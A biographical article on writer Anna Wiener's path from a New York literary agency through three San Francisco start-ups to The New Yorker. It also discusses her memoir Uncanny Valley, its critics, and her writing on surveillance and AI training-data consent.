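# Anna Wiener: from book publishing and start-ups to writing about technology for The New Yorker

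## Jobs in publishing and at three start-ups, 2009 to 2018

Anna Wiener is an American writer who covers Silicon Valley, the technology industry around San Francisco, as a contributing writer for *The New Yorker*. Her best-known work is *Uncanny Valley* (2020), a memoir of her years at start-ups, which are young companies built to grow fast, usually on investors' money before they make a profit. The book was a bestseller, and *The New York Times* named it one of its top ten books of 2020, according to Macmillan's author page, *Anna Wiener*. Most first-hand accounts of the industry come from founders, investors and executives. Wiener joined it from a badly paid job in New York publishing, had no technical training, and spent most of her time there answering customers' questions. Her career is interesting partly for that reason and partly because she has been unusually open about what each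 job paid.

### A literary agency in New York

Wiener grew up in Brooklyn and finished college in 2009, in the aftermath of the financial crisis. *Anna Wiener*, Iversen's profile for Literary Hub, reports her view that no recent year had been worse for people entering the job market. In The Paris Review's *Silicon Valley Hustling*, she recalled going to five networking coffees, each referral leading to another, before somebody sent her the listing for an assistant's job in publishing. She considers such small networks one of the industry's faults and acknowledges that she benefits from them.

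Wiener worked as an assistant at a small literary agency in Manhattan. In the opening pages of her memoir, reprinted in WBUR's *Exploring The 'Uncanny Valley' Of Tech Startup Culture* (2020), she describes answering someone else's phone, reading unsolicited manuscripts, and filing contracts and royalty statements, sometimes in her own desk drawer. She also did freelance proofreading and copy-editing for a small press. A San Francisco Chronicle review that WBUR quoted puts her pay at less than $30,000 a year. She had been an assistant for three years when she began to look elsewhere, so she probably started around 2010.

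Wiener left publishing partly because of the low pay, but she has put more weight on the lack of a next step. She told Reese (2020), in *My Browser History Was This Appalling Record of Someone Wasting Their Life*, that the other publishing jobs she interviewed for were also assistant jobs. She said she would have been willing to put in the time if she had known what it led to. She also said that she had no student loans, one of the advantages that had let her work in publishing.

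### The e-book start-up

While still at the agency, Wiener read about a New York company that had raised $3 million to offer e-books by subscription, and she wrote to its founders. The money was venture capital, which investors put into young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. The White Review's *Anna Wiener's 'Uncanny Valley'* notes that $3 million was not much for the industry, but she did not know that yet. She said in Bookforum's *These companies can really infiltrate your identity* that joining a company investors had approved of made her feel that somebody had approved of her too.

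She calls the business "Netflix-for-ebooks". Subscribers would pay a regular fee to borrow from a whole catalogue instead of buying each e-book separately. Wiener told The Paris Review that the idea attracted investors because nobody had made it work for books at the time. She thought it also mattered that the people pitching it were three charismatic men from prestigious private colleges, each of whom had worked briefly at a successful technology company.

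She joined them in early 2013. The three founders had one other employee, and they paid her $20 an hour, according to The New Republic's *The Uneasy Promise of Life in Silicon Valley*. That rate, about $41,600 for a full-time year, was very low for technology but still a raise for Wiener. She had hoped to contribute what she knew about books, but she mostly ordered snacks for the four men and kept notes on what they liked. The job ended after about three months. The New Republic says the founders noticed how little she had to do and fired her, while The Rumpus' *Tech Is Boring* calls the job a brief trial period. The founders offered to help place her at another start-up, and she accepted rather than go back to publishing.

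The memoir does not name any of Wiener's three technology employers. She has confirmed only the last, GitHub. When Bookforum asked about the missing names, she replied that somebody else would one day write the great GitHub tell-all. Reviewers have identified the other two. The Rumpus names the e-book start-up as Oyster and her next employer, the data analytics company, as Mixpanel.

Sources also disagree about when she changed careers. Gilson writes in *Success would require certain compromises I didn't want to make* that she left the agency at 26, and sets the story in 2014. Wiener's own statements suggest an earlier date. In the memoir, she has just turned 25 in the year Facebook went public (2012). She again gave her age as 25 when Jessica Zack of the San Francisco Chronicle asked her about the 2013 move to San Francisco, in an interview excerpted on the Writer Interviews blog as *Anna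 Wiener* (2020). HuffPost's *'Uncanny Valley' Reveals What It's Really Like To Work In Tech* gives her age in early 2020 as 32, which also fits. The change therefore dates to 2013.

### The data analytics company

The company that interviewed her in San Francisco sold software that records and analyses what people do in its clients' apps and websites. The interview included a section of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Wiener did very well on it, and the company offered her $65,000 a year, more than twice her pay at the agency, with full benefits and $4,000 for moving. She became employee number 19 and the fourth woman there. The chief executive had left college to found the company at 19 or 20. Wiener recalled in *The Stories Silicon Valley Tells Itself in Order to Live* (Goldstein, 2020) that she had been astonished to find 20 people with $12 million in funding and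 more coming in.

She worked in customer support. The customers were other companies, and most of the people who wrote in were men. Often the software was working and the customer had used it wrongly, so Wiener would find the mistake, explain it and then apologise for it. The company called her team "solutions" and later gave her the title of customer success manager.

Her pay rose quickly, with a $10,000 raise after three months and a promotion with another $15,000 at the end of her first year. These raises brought her salary to the $90,000 that Reese reports for 2014, when Wiener was 26. This was a lot of money for a former publishing assistant, but some people around her earned six times as much. In The New Inquiry's *Life on Autopilot*, she recalled that one chief executive liked to tweet that customer support was a start-up's secret weapon, although support staff were among the lowest-paid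 people in his company. When Wiener was promoted, her manager compared her with a male colleague, praising him as strategic and her for loving the customers. Shen and Lasky's *An Interview with Anna Wiener* mentions this scene from her memoir.

Wiener told Reese that a client connected the software to its app or website, where it could log anything a user pressed, swiped or typed. The client received reports that combined many users' actions and showed the routes they took through the app or website, so that it could steer more of them, more quickly, towards whatever earned it money. One feature, called "People", displayed a single user's activity next to personal details and let the client send that user targeted messages. Wiener gave the example of a client that wants to find 26-year-olds who are on their iPhones between two and six in the morning and sell them a weighted blanket.

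While Wiener worked there, the company did not sell the data or combine one person's records from different clients' apps. She objected that people using the apps usually had no idea the company was collecting their data. The small print of a well-established app would normally disclose data collection, but it did not necessarily name the outside company doing it.

That outside company's staff could also look at the data. Employees called this access "God Mode": Wiener could open a client's account and see what the client had collected about its own users. Such arrangements are practical for small companies and convenient for support workers, since anyone on the staff can fix a fault. But Wiener told Jezebel that the industry handled these permissions casually, perhaps recklessly, and that the smaller the company, the likelier it was that everyone could see everything. God Mode also gave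 employees a good view of the rest of the industry, because the clients were themselves technology companies. In the memoir she writes that she and her colleagues tried not to talk about it.

"Down for the Cause", or DFTC, was the company's phrase for the loyalty it expected. HuffPost gives the memoir's definition as putting the company first. This was more about treating the company's success as a personal mission than about any particular duty. Wiener told Shen and Lasky about a meeting in which her manager had the team write down the five smartest people they knew, then asked why those people did not work there. She assumed this was a quirk of her own workplace until a friend who had read the memoir told her of having the same experience. Wiener told Gilson that she did want to be down for the cause, and for a while she was.

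The job's appeal wore off. According to HuffPost's account of the memoir, the chief executive micromanaged his staff and once made Wiener cry in a meeting. When a male colleague harassed her verbally, a manager told her that this was simply who he was. Meanwhile, the company was growing and its salespeople were taking over more of the office. Close to burnt out, Wiener looked for another job and, now that she had start-up experience, got her first choice.

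### GitHub

The new employer, GitHub, runs a website where programmers store code, track changes and work together. Much of that code is open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. GitHub made its money by charging large corporations for the service. Wiener had completed a year at the analytics company, so she must have joined GitHub in 2014 or later. GitHub was recovering from a scandal over gender-based harassment and presented itself as a company trying to change. It had recently raised $100 million and spent some of it on an office with a replica of the Oval Office.

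Wiener again worked in support, now largely from her apartment, and her salary reached about $100,000. The job was much less demanding, and she spent it sending emails and staying online. She told HuffPost that she had been happiest in technology during her excited first months in San Francisco and after she burned out, when she decided simply to exchange her time for money. She was less positive when she spoke to Reese, saying that support work never built into anything and that at seven in the evening she often could not account for what she had done or learned that day. By this time she was also writing for magazines.

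One part of the work did require judgment. People could post things on GitHub that had little to do with programming, and Wiener joined the Terms of Service team, which dealt with inappropriate material. According to The Rumpus, she and three colleagues had almost no official guidance on what the site allowed, so they largely made up the policy as they went along. Their rule on nudity, for instance, was that nipples needed some context. The Paris Review adds that her support work made her an accidental witness to Gamergate, a harassment campaign aimed at women in the video game world, and Pizzagate, a false conspiracy theory about a child-abuse ring linked to Democratic politicians. Wiener told Jezebel that the industry handled such episodes badly because everyone was in over their heads.

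She left GitHub in 2018, once it was clear she could earn a living as a writer. According to Publishers Weekly's *Uncanny Valley* (2019), she first bought the shares her vested stock options entitled her to. A stock option is the right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, and it becomes valuable if the company later sells for more. Microsoft bought GitHub that year, and The White Review puts Wiener's gain in six figures, so the sale may have earned her a year's salary or more. Some of her colleagues got nothing because they could not find the cash to exercise their options before a deadline. They were largely women in non-technical jobs, whose lower salaries had left them without the savings. The Rumpus reports that GitHub had promised some of them more time, but the board vetoed the extension.

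*The Silicon Valley Dream Was Always a Fantasy*, an episode of the podcast What Next, says Wiener spent four years at the three start-ups, while a New York Times review says five. The dates, early 2013 to 2018, fit five years better.

### Publishing and technology as workplaces

Wiener has compared her two industries in most of her interviews, in terms that have become less flattering to technology over time. At first, she was struck by how fast technology moved. She told Bookforum that the industry "offered nothing but future". People in publishing were expected to wait their turn, whereas the e-book founders had an idea and immediately got money to try it.

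She also found it socially restful. In New York she had felt obliged to keep up with culture and to be cool about it. Nobody in San Francisco cared what she had read, and she told Iversen that this was like letting her guard down. But she stood out in other ways. She had gone from an all-female office to one where she was the fourth woman among 20 people, and she began wearing the same outdoor clothes and work boots as her colleagues.

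She sees little difference between publishing and technology in who gets in. Publishing relies on contacts and on taste, an idea she considers full of assumptions about class, race and sex. It also pays so little that many people cannot afford to start. Technology companies claim to reward ability alone, but the analytics company eventually advertised for support staff with "relevant work experience or a degree from a good college", though its chief executive had no degree. In The Paris Review, she compared the two industries to someone who went to Yale and someone who dropped out of Stanford.

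Wiener told Reese that publishing has reasons for taking its time over what it releases, though she had not seen them when she was an assistant waiting for a better job.

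## Writing for magazines: book reviews, n+1 and The New Yorker

Wiener moved to San Francisco thinking she would write short stories or a novel, but wrote emails instead, she told The New Inquiry. At the analytics company she spent her days explaining software to customers and drafting marketing copy, and she felt she lost her own writing voice to a corporate one. "My brain is too porous," she told Goldstein, meaning that she could not keep office writing and creative writing apart. She told Rice (2020) in *Q+A*, an interview for the journalists' network Study Hall, that for a while she thought marketing copy might be her career.

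Her job at GitHub left her more time to write. In Poets & Writers' *Ten Questions for Anna Wiener* (2020), she said that on her best days there she did support work from about 7 a.m. to 2 p.m., took a walk, ate something, and then wrote. She thought the full-time job had helped by forcing her to use the hours that remained.

### Book reviews and interviews

Her early work was mostly literary. A contributor's note written after her move, for her piece *The Most Wonderful Staircase* in the online magazine The Offing, lists Pacific Standard, Gigantic, The Paris Review Daily and Gawker among the places she had published. Pieces under her name at VICE include an interview with the critic and memoirist Vivian Gornick and a roundtable on the short-story writer Lucia Berlin, whose speakers included Lydia Davis and one of Berlin's sons.

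She was most productive in 2015, when she published over a dozen reviews and articles. The New Republic, in its review of her memoir, judged that this was too little to live on but about as much as anyone with another full-time job could manage. Several of them appeared in the magazine itself, starting in April with a review of Renata Adler's collected nonfiction.

In August 2015 she reviewed *The Beautiful Bureaucrat*, Helen Phillips's novel about the menace of dull office work, under the headline "The Data-Entry Dystopia". The New Republic identifies this as the first time she wrote about her own workplace in technology. Wiener read the novel as a story about Big Data, the mass collection of information about people. The Rumpus' *The Beautiful Cubicle Farm* (2015) picked out a passage in which she connected the novel to current worries about who records the small details of people's lives,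 and why. She had recently worked for a company that sold software for recording such details. In the longer extract on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, she writes just as much about work itself and where "one's own small life" is heading.

Her reviewing then turned to technology. The New Republic's *Anna Wiener Latest Articles* lists twelve pieces between April 2015 and May 2018. Of the six from 2015, only the Phillips review has much to do with technology. The others cover subjects such as architecture, old Paris and friendship between women. All six from 2016 onwards are about technology or the people who work in it, including one on table tennis as Silicon Valley's favourite sport and a magazine feature on hackers who hope to defeat death. The change came in January 2016, just after she had written the n+1 piece and a few months before it was published.

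Two of the 2016 reviews give an idea of her taste. One was about Ellen Ullman, a programmer who wrote a memoir of an earlier Silicon Valley, *Close to the Machine* (1997). Wiener was still recommending the book to interviewers in 2020. The other was about *Magic and Loss*, in which Virginia Heffernan argues that the internet is a work of art. Judging by the extract from the review Heffernan posted on her website as *The Meaning of Online Life*, Wiener loved the writing and thought the art was in Heffernan's prose style. Heffernan called the review brilliant.

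### The n+1 piece

The short work that made Wiener's name began as another book review. She had been talking to Dayna Tortorici, her editor at the New York literary magazine n+1, about reviewing *Lean Out*. The book collected essays responding to *Lean In*, the Facebook executive Sheryl Sandberg's bestseller advising women on getting ahead at work. Wiener told Rice that she had planned to add a few anecdotes from her own job to make the review more personal, but the anecdotes eventually replaced the review entirely. She wrote the piece in late 2015, and n+1 published it as "Uncanny Valley" in spring 2016.

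The New Republic calls the piece an essay, while Iversen, in *Anna Wiener*, calls it a fictionalized account. Wiener has used both words. On her website, she describes it as "lightly fictionalized". She told Rice that she did not know exactly what to call it, and that everything in it was true but she had compressed the time. It therefore seems to be a personal essay about things that happened, though it is not a reliable guide to their order or the time between them. Iversen's label is defensible but suggests more invention than Wiener admits to.

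One scene shows how closely the piece follows Wiener's life. In an extract on the technology blog Global Nerdy, the narrator emails a woman and expects to be hailed as the change the industry needs. The woman immediately warns her never to put complaints about sexism in writing without a lawyer ready. Wiener described what may be the same episode to The New Inquiry. She had listed a series of incidents in a self-assessment for her annual review, then left some of it out after hearing that such complaints would not help her at a company with no formal way to report them.

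After publication, Tortorici encouraged Wiener to keep exploring the subject. Wiener told Poets & Writers that Tortorici's "Stop hedging" was the best writing advice she had ever had. She had never taken notes on her employers intending to publish them, and she was surprised by how much she had enjoyed the work. She compared the discovery to opening a door and finding a new room in her house.

She had, however, written about a job before, in an essay on being a receptionist at a production music company soon after college. She named the company and told nobody there about the essay. She later told Rice that both were mistakes, and that naming the company had been ungenerous.

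The n+1 piece spread quickly online. The writer and programmer Paul Ford called it "a great catalog of Silicon Valley self-deceptions" in April 2016, and the journalist Leigh Alexander recommended it too. The New Republic says the piece instantly made Wiener one of the industry's few highbrow critics.

The reaction from start-up workers is more informative because it bears on whether her experience was typical. Many wrote to say they felt the same and had not known anyone else did. Pete Tosiello, who later interviewed her for The Paris Review, was one of them. He had been working 80-hour weeks at a failing data start-up in Manhattan and recognised the childish conformity, the circular marketing talk and the insular group of male executives. Until then, Wiener had believed her company was unusual. The emails show that the problems went beyond one eccentric chief executive, but they cannot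 establish how common such workplaces were, since people with happier jobs had less reason to write.

### Why she left technology

Wiener stayed at GitHub for almost two years after the piece appeared. Profiles tend to attribute her eventual departure to disillusionment. Reese describes her as a feminist who "wised up" after a few years in which she put up with sexual remarks at work, found that she had less equity than her male colleagues, and grew uneasy about the analytics company's tracking software.

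"I didn't leave on heroic terms," Wiener told Goldstein. She left when it was clear that she could make a living in another industry, and she thought she would otherwise still be at GitHub or somewhere much like it. She also warned Kinfolk against reading her story as a hero's journey, since she had never had a particular goal and had followed whatever looked interesting.

The two explanations are compatible if disillusionment explains why she wanted to leave and money explains when she left. The dates support this reading, because she would have left sooner if disillusionment alone had been enough. Her complaints about surveillance and sexism mostly concern the analytics company, and she left that company for another technology job. She then stayed in the industry for roughly three more years, with the same objections and a higher salary.

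Fear and insecurity also kept her in technology. She told The New Inquiry that a technology job offered health insurance and a life on autopilot, which felt safer at a time of political turmoil. She felt she was on the winning team, though she no longer wanted to be. In the memoir she writes that she had the luxury, if not the courage, to do something about her situation. When Gilson asked about that line, Wiener said the luxury was largely financial and listed other advantages, including her citizenship, her degree and a large social network.

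In her interview with Rice, Wiener adds two more immediate reasons for leaving GitHub. Moderating content there had burned her out, because it meant looking at "all this garbage every day". She had also sold her book in late 2017, and although her manager knew and was supportive, she did not think it right to write about the company while it was paying her. She left in February 2018, before writing any of the chapters about it.

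### The New Yorker

By January 2020 Wiener was a contributing writer at *The New Yorker*, and she still uses that title on her website. A contributing writer writes regularly for a magazine under an agreement but is not a staff writer. Gilson and others call her a technology correspondent, which describes her subject better than her position. She was already writing about technology for the magazine before her memoir came out. Rice, for example, admired how she wrote about the tedious daily work of moderating a message board with libertarian leanings, a job similar to the one Wiener had just left.

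Tosiello listed the gatekeeping of venture capital and seed accelerators among the subjects of Wiener's early articles. Seed accelerators are programmes that give very young companies a little money and training in return for shares. Wiener had reported on the best-known accelerator, Y Combinator, in a piece about Demo Day, the event where its companies present themselves. Tosiello also noted Wiener's interest in the odd combination of Californian bohemianism and corporate libertarianism.

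Wiener told Gilson that, as a reporter rather than a technology worker, she can put things in context and has no personal commitment to protect, but that an outsider misses a lot. To make up for this, she talks to as many people as possible who know an institution from the inside. Her old career occasionally complicates her reporting. She had signed an agreement when she visited Uber's office as a technology worker. It still applied when she returned as a journalist, so she had to ask the company for a copy.

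In January 2021 the magazine published Wiener's "You've Got Mail", an essay on Substack, a service that lets writers sell email newsletters to subscribers and takes a share of the income. Substack claimed to be the future of media, and Wiener asked whether people should want that future. A year earlier she had told Goldstein that start-up founders typically begin with a fair criticism of an institution, then build a way around it instead of engaging with what is broken. Her two examples were media gatekeeping and student debt. She made a similar complaint to The Paris Review about coding boot camps, the short courses that promise a programming job without a degree. She thought they were valuable to most people who finished them, but that they reflected a cynical view of what education is for.

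In her article on the San Francisco bakery Tartine, Wiener traced how a well-loved neighbourhood shop became a world-famous brand and examined its business model, which combines food with real estate, according to Longreads, a site that recommends long magazine articles. Longreads has included her work in its weekly selections at least four times.

Some of her work has little to do with start-ups. In June 2022 she wrote about Foley artists, who make a film's everyday noises by hand, usually with objects unlike the ones on screen. The summary on Bunk, a site that gathers writing about American history, describes deception as an essential part of the job and gives the examples of jello in a T-shirt for E.T. and scratchy potpourri for the Mummy.

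In "The Insidious Charms of the Entrepreneurial Work Ethic", from January 2025, Wiener returned to the subject of the n+1 piece. The subtitle is addressed to a passionate, purpose-driven worker who dreams big and works hard, and it ends, "And now they've got you where they want you." Wiener had been making a version of this argument in interviews since 2020. She told Goldstein that she had coped with her last years in technology by treating her job as a job, which at many start-ups felt like breaking a pact. She thought most technology workers would benefit from doing the same, partly because it might get them talking about who was paid what. She objected most to the idea that a person's economic output measures their worth.

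Wiener told The New Inquiry that some people find fulfilment at work, mostly those who have some control over what they do, but that nobody should expect a job to supply it. She told Poets & Writers that when she is absorbed in a piece, she may stay up until four in the morning revising one sentence forty times.

### Writing about artificial intelligence

Wiener was thinking about automated conversation well before chatbots became popular. In a passage of the memoir that The New Republic quotes, she recalls feeling like a bot as she soothed customers, "an intelligent artifice" instead of an artificial intelligence. She told The New Inquiry that technology companies undervalued support work partly because they saw human interaction as inefficient and assumed they should automate anything they could.

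For *The New Yorker*'s A.I. issue of November 2023, Wiener profiled Holly Herndon, a musician who uses AI and campaigns over how developers obtain their data. Herndon grew up singing in church and in choirs in East Tennessee and earned a doctorate at Stanford's centre for computer music, according to Scientific American. She began experimenting with machine learning in 2015. For her 2019 album *PROTO*, she, Mathew Dryhurst and the programmer Jules LaPlace built a system called Spawn and trained it on human voices. She has since made models that let anyone perform in her voice.

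Herndon objects to training AI models on people's work without asking them. Models learn by analysing huge collections of text, images or sound, much of which developers have gathered from the internet. Dryhurst set out the argument in ArtReview's *AI Art and the Problem of Consent*. Sampling a record or making a collage produces one new work from pieces of old ones, whereas a model trained on an artist's work can generate an unlimited number of new works in that artist's style or likeness. Dryhurst and Herndon call this "spawning" and consider it far more consequential than sampling, so they do not think the customs around sampling are a sufficient guide.

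They founded a company, also called Spawning, with Jordan Meyer and Patrick Hoepner. Metacast's *‘Artificial Intelligence?’ No, Collective Intelligence* describes the company's purpose as working out how artists, and everyone else who puts things on the internet, could consent to the use of their work as training data. The "consent layer" is this missing step between publishing a work and training on it. In outline, the maker of a song or picture states whether developers may use it, the statement goes into a record that software can read, and developers check the record before training and leave out whatever people have refused. The last step is the weak point, because the scheme depends on developers' goodwill unless a law or contract obliges them to check, and a refusal that arrives after training doesn't change the existing model.

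People may also want something simpler than detailed permissions. In Adobe Design's *Rethinking creativity in the digital era*, one of Spawning's founders described an experiment with recordings that tested which kinds of consent the public would like. Participants did not want to think about every possible use of their data, but they liked being asked. The organisers ended up putting most of the recordings into the public domain. Spawning has also assembled a very large collection of public-domain images, which developers can use without permission. This makes it easier to train models fairly, but it does not help artists whose copyrighted work is already in someone else's dataset.

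In April 2025 Wiener wrote about AI and literature in a review of *Searches*, an essay collection by the journalist and novelist Vauhini Vara that includes Vara's conversations with ChatGPT. The review, "Can A.I. Writing Be More Than a Gimmick?", opens with the first of these conversations, in a passage that RealClearBooks reproduced under the same title (2025). Vara asks whether she can paste in some of her writing and just hear the chatbot's reaction. Wiener writes that this is "of course, O.K. with the chatbot", and Vara then admits to it that she is nervous.

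## Uncanny Valley: what the memoir argues and where critics disagree

After the n+1 piece, Wiener knew she would want to do more, but she thought the material needed distance and put it aside. She told Vice's *Anna Wiener’s “Uncanny Valley” Wants to Know* that the idea "took on a new urgency" in 2017. She did not say why, but the presidential election of November 2016 is a likely reason, since the memoir builds towards it and, according to The White Review, the epilogue takes place a few days afterwards.

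### Writing and selling the book

At work, Wiener emailed herself overheard remarks that she found funny, rather than keeping a notebook. She ended up with several thousand of these emails. Some were only a phrase, such as "We are at war," but she told Rice that she could always remember who had said it and in what context. She also went back to her old text messages and emails.

Wiener had much fuller records of her time at the analytics company, where she was in the office every day, than of her time at GitHub, where she worked mostly from home. She interviewed former colleagues from both companies, and for GitHub she also interviewed people from departments she had barely known. The later chapters therefore probably rely more on other people's memories. She merged some colleagues into composite characters to hide who had said what. Some of the people she spoke to had signed agreements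 not to criticise their former employers, and lawyers read the manuscript. Wiener told Jezebel that the people she names had all read their sections and given her edits. The memoir is therefore better evidence of what start-up offices were like than of what any one employee did.

She had thought about writing a novel instead, which would have given her more freedom. But she told Goldstein that nobody would have believed it, and she worried that people would take it for satire.

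Wiener spent much of 2017 writing the first half of the memoir, which covers 2012 to early 2014, and used it as her proposal to publishers. Editors asked her what happened next, and she felt that some of them would have liked her to be "a little bit more sexually harassed". She sold the book late that year, with only the first half written. On 9 January 2018, Shelf Awareness' *Movies* (2018) reported that Universal had optioned the film rights. Wiener left GitHub in February and then began the second half, which covers late 2014 to 2016.

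Farrar, Straus and Giroux had hoped to publish *Uncanny Valley* in early 2019, but the memoir came out on 14 January 2020. *The New Yorker* ran an excerpt in 2019 under the title "Four Years in Startups", and Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review.

The film adaptation seems to have stalled. Women and Hollywood's *Elizabeth Banks to Produce Adaptation of Tech Novel "Uncanny Valley"* reported that several bidders had competed for the rights. Banks, Max Handelman and Michael De Luca were to produce it, with Wiener as an executive producer. The site repeated a description of the story as being about a start-up "on its last gasps", whose workers give up hope of getting rich from an IPO. That description fits the memoir poorly, because both of Wiener's San Francisco employers in the book are thriving. Movie Insider lists the film as in development, with no cast and no progress since March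 2018. Blood (2025) wrote about a different film called *Uncanny Valley*, for which the actor and director Natasha Lyonne planned to use generative AI.

### The argument

Wiener wanted to show the industry from the position of a low-level employee. She told Goldstein that there were exceptions to the usual founders' stories, including Kate Losse's *The Boy Kings* (2012), and that she hoped for more. In her account, an ordinary employee sees mostly disorder. Designers make apps feel effortless, but the code and the organisations behind them are messy, and everything depends on people talking to each other and making decisions. She wanted readers to hear how those people speak and how they justify what they build.

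She also argues that people in technology will not admit how powerful they have become, which she described to The Paris Review as a "pervasive, willful reluctance". Founders who started as underdogs still see themselves that way after they have won, because nobody wants to represent the new corporate America. One scene in the memoir, which The White Review picks out, shows this attitude. A group of robotics experts tells Wiener that the remaining obstacles to self-driving cars are cultural, not technical, and that the biggest is public opinion. They talk about the public's doubts as one more problem to solve.

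Wiener calls meritocracy, the idea that people rise by ability alone, a "cover story for social inequities". If successful people have earned their position, nobody has to explain why investors backed them and not somebody else, or why the supposedly brilliant people all look the same. People from underrepresented groups seem to her to need strong formal qualifications to get in, and she thinks the word "nontechnical" is often used to discredit them. She told Vice that she once had to find a content strategist who could write well about data. She thought this was harder than finding most kinds of engineer, but the job probably paid half an engineer's salary at best.

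Wiener thinks these problems existed before Silicon Valley. She calls it "capitalism on steroids", where venture capital and weak regulation speed up what American business already does. In her account, the countercultural idealism of the late twentieth century turned into a dislike of government and institutions, and investors' money then made this arrogance respectable. She therefore has little faith in sending engineers back to study the liberal arts, or in users logging off. Speaking to The Paris Review, she suggested changing how companies distribute stock options, choose their boards and hire, as well as their practice of giving departing employees generous severance pay in return for silence. She would also like the industry to have closer ties with government and universities, but not the kind it already has with the National Security Agency and Stanford.

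Near the end of the memoir, Wiener writes, "I was looking for stories; I should have seen a system." The stories are those of individual founders. She had spent years looking for the feelings and ideals behind ambitious young men's companies, and she came to see this interest as a way of easing her own guilt. The system is the set of incentives that rewards these men for behaving as they do. Her friend Moira Weigel, a writer and critic, used to tell her that if Mark Zuckerberg didn't exist, the industry would invent him. On this view, knowing a founder, or even liking him, explains very little about what his company does, because someone else in the job would probably do much the same.

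### Companies without names

The memoir's best-known device is to describe companies without naming them. Facebook is "the social network everyone hated" and Google is "a search-engine giant down in Mountain View". Amazon, Airbnb, Uber and Wiener's own employers get similar labels.

Wiener's reasons for not naming companies were partly aesthetic. She told Jezebel that many of them are tacky, that she hates how their names look on a page, and that a name reminds readers of whatever the company was last in the news for. She also doubted that all of them would last. Her other reason was political: she thinks the companies are interchangeable. The emails that followed the n+1 piece had convinced her that her experiences were not unique to one company. She told Rice that she had not made the choice for legal reasons, and that it was easy to find out where she had worked.

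Malcolm Harris, reviewing the memoir for The New Republic, agreed that the device makes familiar monopolies look strange again, but thought that it "sometimes goes too far". His example was a film that Wiener identifies only by its plot, in which hackers find out that their world is a simulation. He had to stop and guess that she meant *The Matrix*. The objection is fair, because calling Facebook a social network reduces a famous brand to the ordinary service it provides, while leaving out a film's title only makes the reader guess, without revealing anything about corporations.

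Describing companies without naming them is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they are interchangeable. Readers recognise Google and GitHub from a few words because no other company fits the description. Wiener allows for this when she says that her employers had distinct products but shared the same emotional and political office life. The claim is convincing about workplaces but less so about the giants, whose power comes largely from having no close substitute.

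### Ignorance and surveillance

The Atlantic (2020) suggested that the most repeated phrase in the memoir may be "I did not know." Critics disagree about how to interpret the phrase, especially in Wiener's account of the analytics company and its tracking software.

The harshest review, in The White Review, discusses two scenes set after Edward Snowden revealed the American government's mass surveillance in 2013. In one, a former colleague is unmoved by the news and tells Wiener, "Come on, we worked at a surveillance company." In the other, at the opera, Wiener asks a friend who campaigns for digital rights whether he thinks she works at a surveillance company. He replies that he thought she would never ask. The review calls this apparent naivety "quite reckless", because if somebody who handles the data can fail to notice the question, readers may decide that they can ignore it too. The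 reviewer adds that Wiener's awakening comes too late to be of much use.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, admires the same material. He told Roell, in *The Best Books on the Politics of Information*, that Wiener captures the complicated ways employees deny to themselves that they are part of the surveillance industry.

Wiener's explanation is close to his. She told Jezebel that she had not thought about surveillance until the Snowden story broke and a colleague began to describe their work in those terms. She said that almost none of the people she knew meant any harm, but they lived in a small world with little sense of history or of what their products did outside it. Looking back, she wanted to understand "the conditions in which we were all so unprepared".

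The text mostly supports Farrell. Wiener reports that she and her colleagues tried not to talk about their access to clients' data, which suggests that it worried them. The friend's reply at the opera is a joke at her expense. She also attributes her failure to think about data collection to her "myopia" and "sense of security", so she doesn't seem to be excusing herself. But The White Review is right that the book rarely describes the consequences of this data collection. Readers learn very little about the people in the records, compared with how much they learn about the people who could look at them.

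### Detachment as criticism

Most reviewers admired Wiener's prose. The most interesting disagreement about the book is whether its cool, amused style can work as criticism, and Bergman (2020), in *A Stranger in Silicon Valley*, makes the best case that it cannot. She enjoys Wiener's comparison of two venture capitalists in conversation to a pair of ATMs, but finds that Wiener tends to note disturbing things without asking about them. For example, Wiener describes a woman screaming in the street, dragging one leg and wearing only a torn T-shirt with a technology company's logo, and then moves on. The book contains little about gig workers or the factories that make the industry's expensive devices.

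Bergman also notices that the bluntest judgements usually come from people other than Wiener. A former colleague uses the word "surveillance", and somebody at GitHub compares the money from the company's sale to a conflict diamond. Bergman finds Wiener's own generalisations shallow. Wiener calls blind faith in arrogant young men from the suburbs a "global affliction", which makes it sound like a weakness of character and leaves out how those men gained and kept their power. Wiener anticipates the complaint by wondering whether she just "wasn't a systems thinker". Bergman thinks this is close to a cop-out, but forgives it because Wiener observes so well.

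Jason Kehe made a related complaint in *Wired*. He called Wiener a master of description but thought she never resolved the contradictions in her industry, her city or her own life.

Lauren Oyler was more satisfied. In the extract from her *New York Times* review on LitLovers, a site for book clubs, she says the book's real strength is its "careful parsing" of complicated motives and their consequences. In *Ascent of a techno-sceptic*, a reprint of the review's opening, she says the memoir is for former liberal arts majors who half-heartedly resist living through apps, and that Wiener gives them details to flesh out fears they already have.

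Wiener has defended the restraint as a choice. She told Rice that readers can tell when a writer has an axe to grind, and that she had tried to be generous and fair, "which might make it more of an indictment". She said she was ambivalent about most of her experiences, though morally clear about a few. She told Vice she hoped her personal story would illuminate "a more important, structural narrative".

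Farrell thinks it does, and that the line about stories and systems undervalues the book. He had considered recommending Shoshana Zuboff's study of what she calls surveillance capitalism, but felt that such books treat Silicon Valley as if a single, all-consuming logic drove it. Wiener shows the system through people who only half believe in it, and she also lets the believers speak. She presents one of them, a founder Farrell identifies as Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, as bright and compassionate. Farrell's best example is her team at GitHub, where four people moderated the posts of nine million users. People on the far right began using the site in ways its designers had never expected. Readers can see from this, without any theory, that a company which saves money on staff will lose control of its platform.

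That example is a good answer to the charge that anecdotes cannot explain anything. It does not answer Bergman's point about scope, because Wiener could only tell stories about what she had seen, which did not include the work of gig workers and factory hands. Her interviews are more direct than the book. The stock options, boards and severance agreements she listed for The Paris Review are the kind of explanation Bergman found lacking in the memoir.

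### Her own success

Harris, writing in *The New Republic*, wondered why Wiener plays down her success when the memoir calls selling out "our generation's premier aspiration". She had money in the bank and a position at *The New Yorker*, and she had published regularly while still at GitHub, including in *The New Republic*. He thought these facts belonged to a story that the book "doesn't quite want to tell".

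The critic was not accusing Wiener of anything very bad. He pointed out that she had never given up her critical writing, and he found it hard to connect her support emails with any serious harm. He even thought the book would be much worse without her embarrassment.

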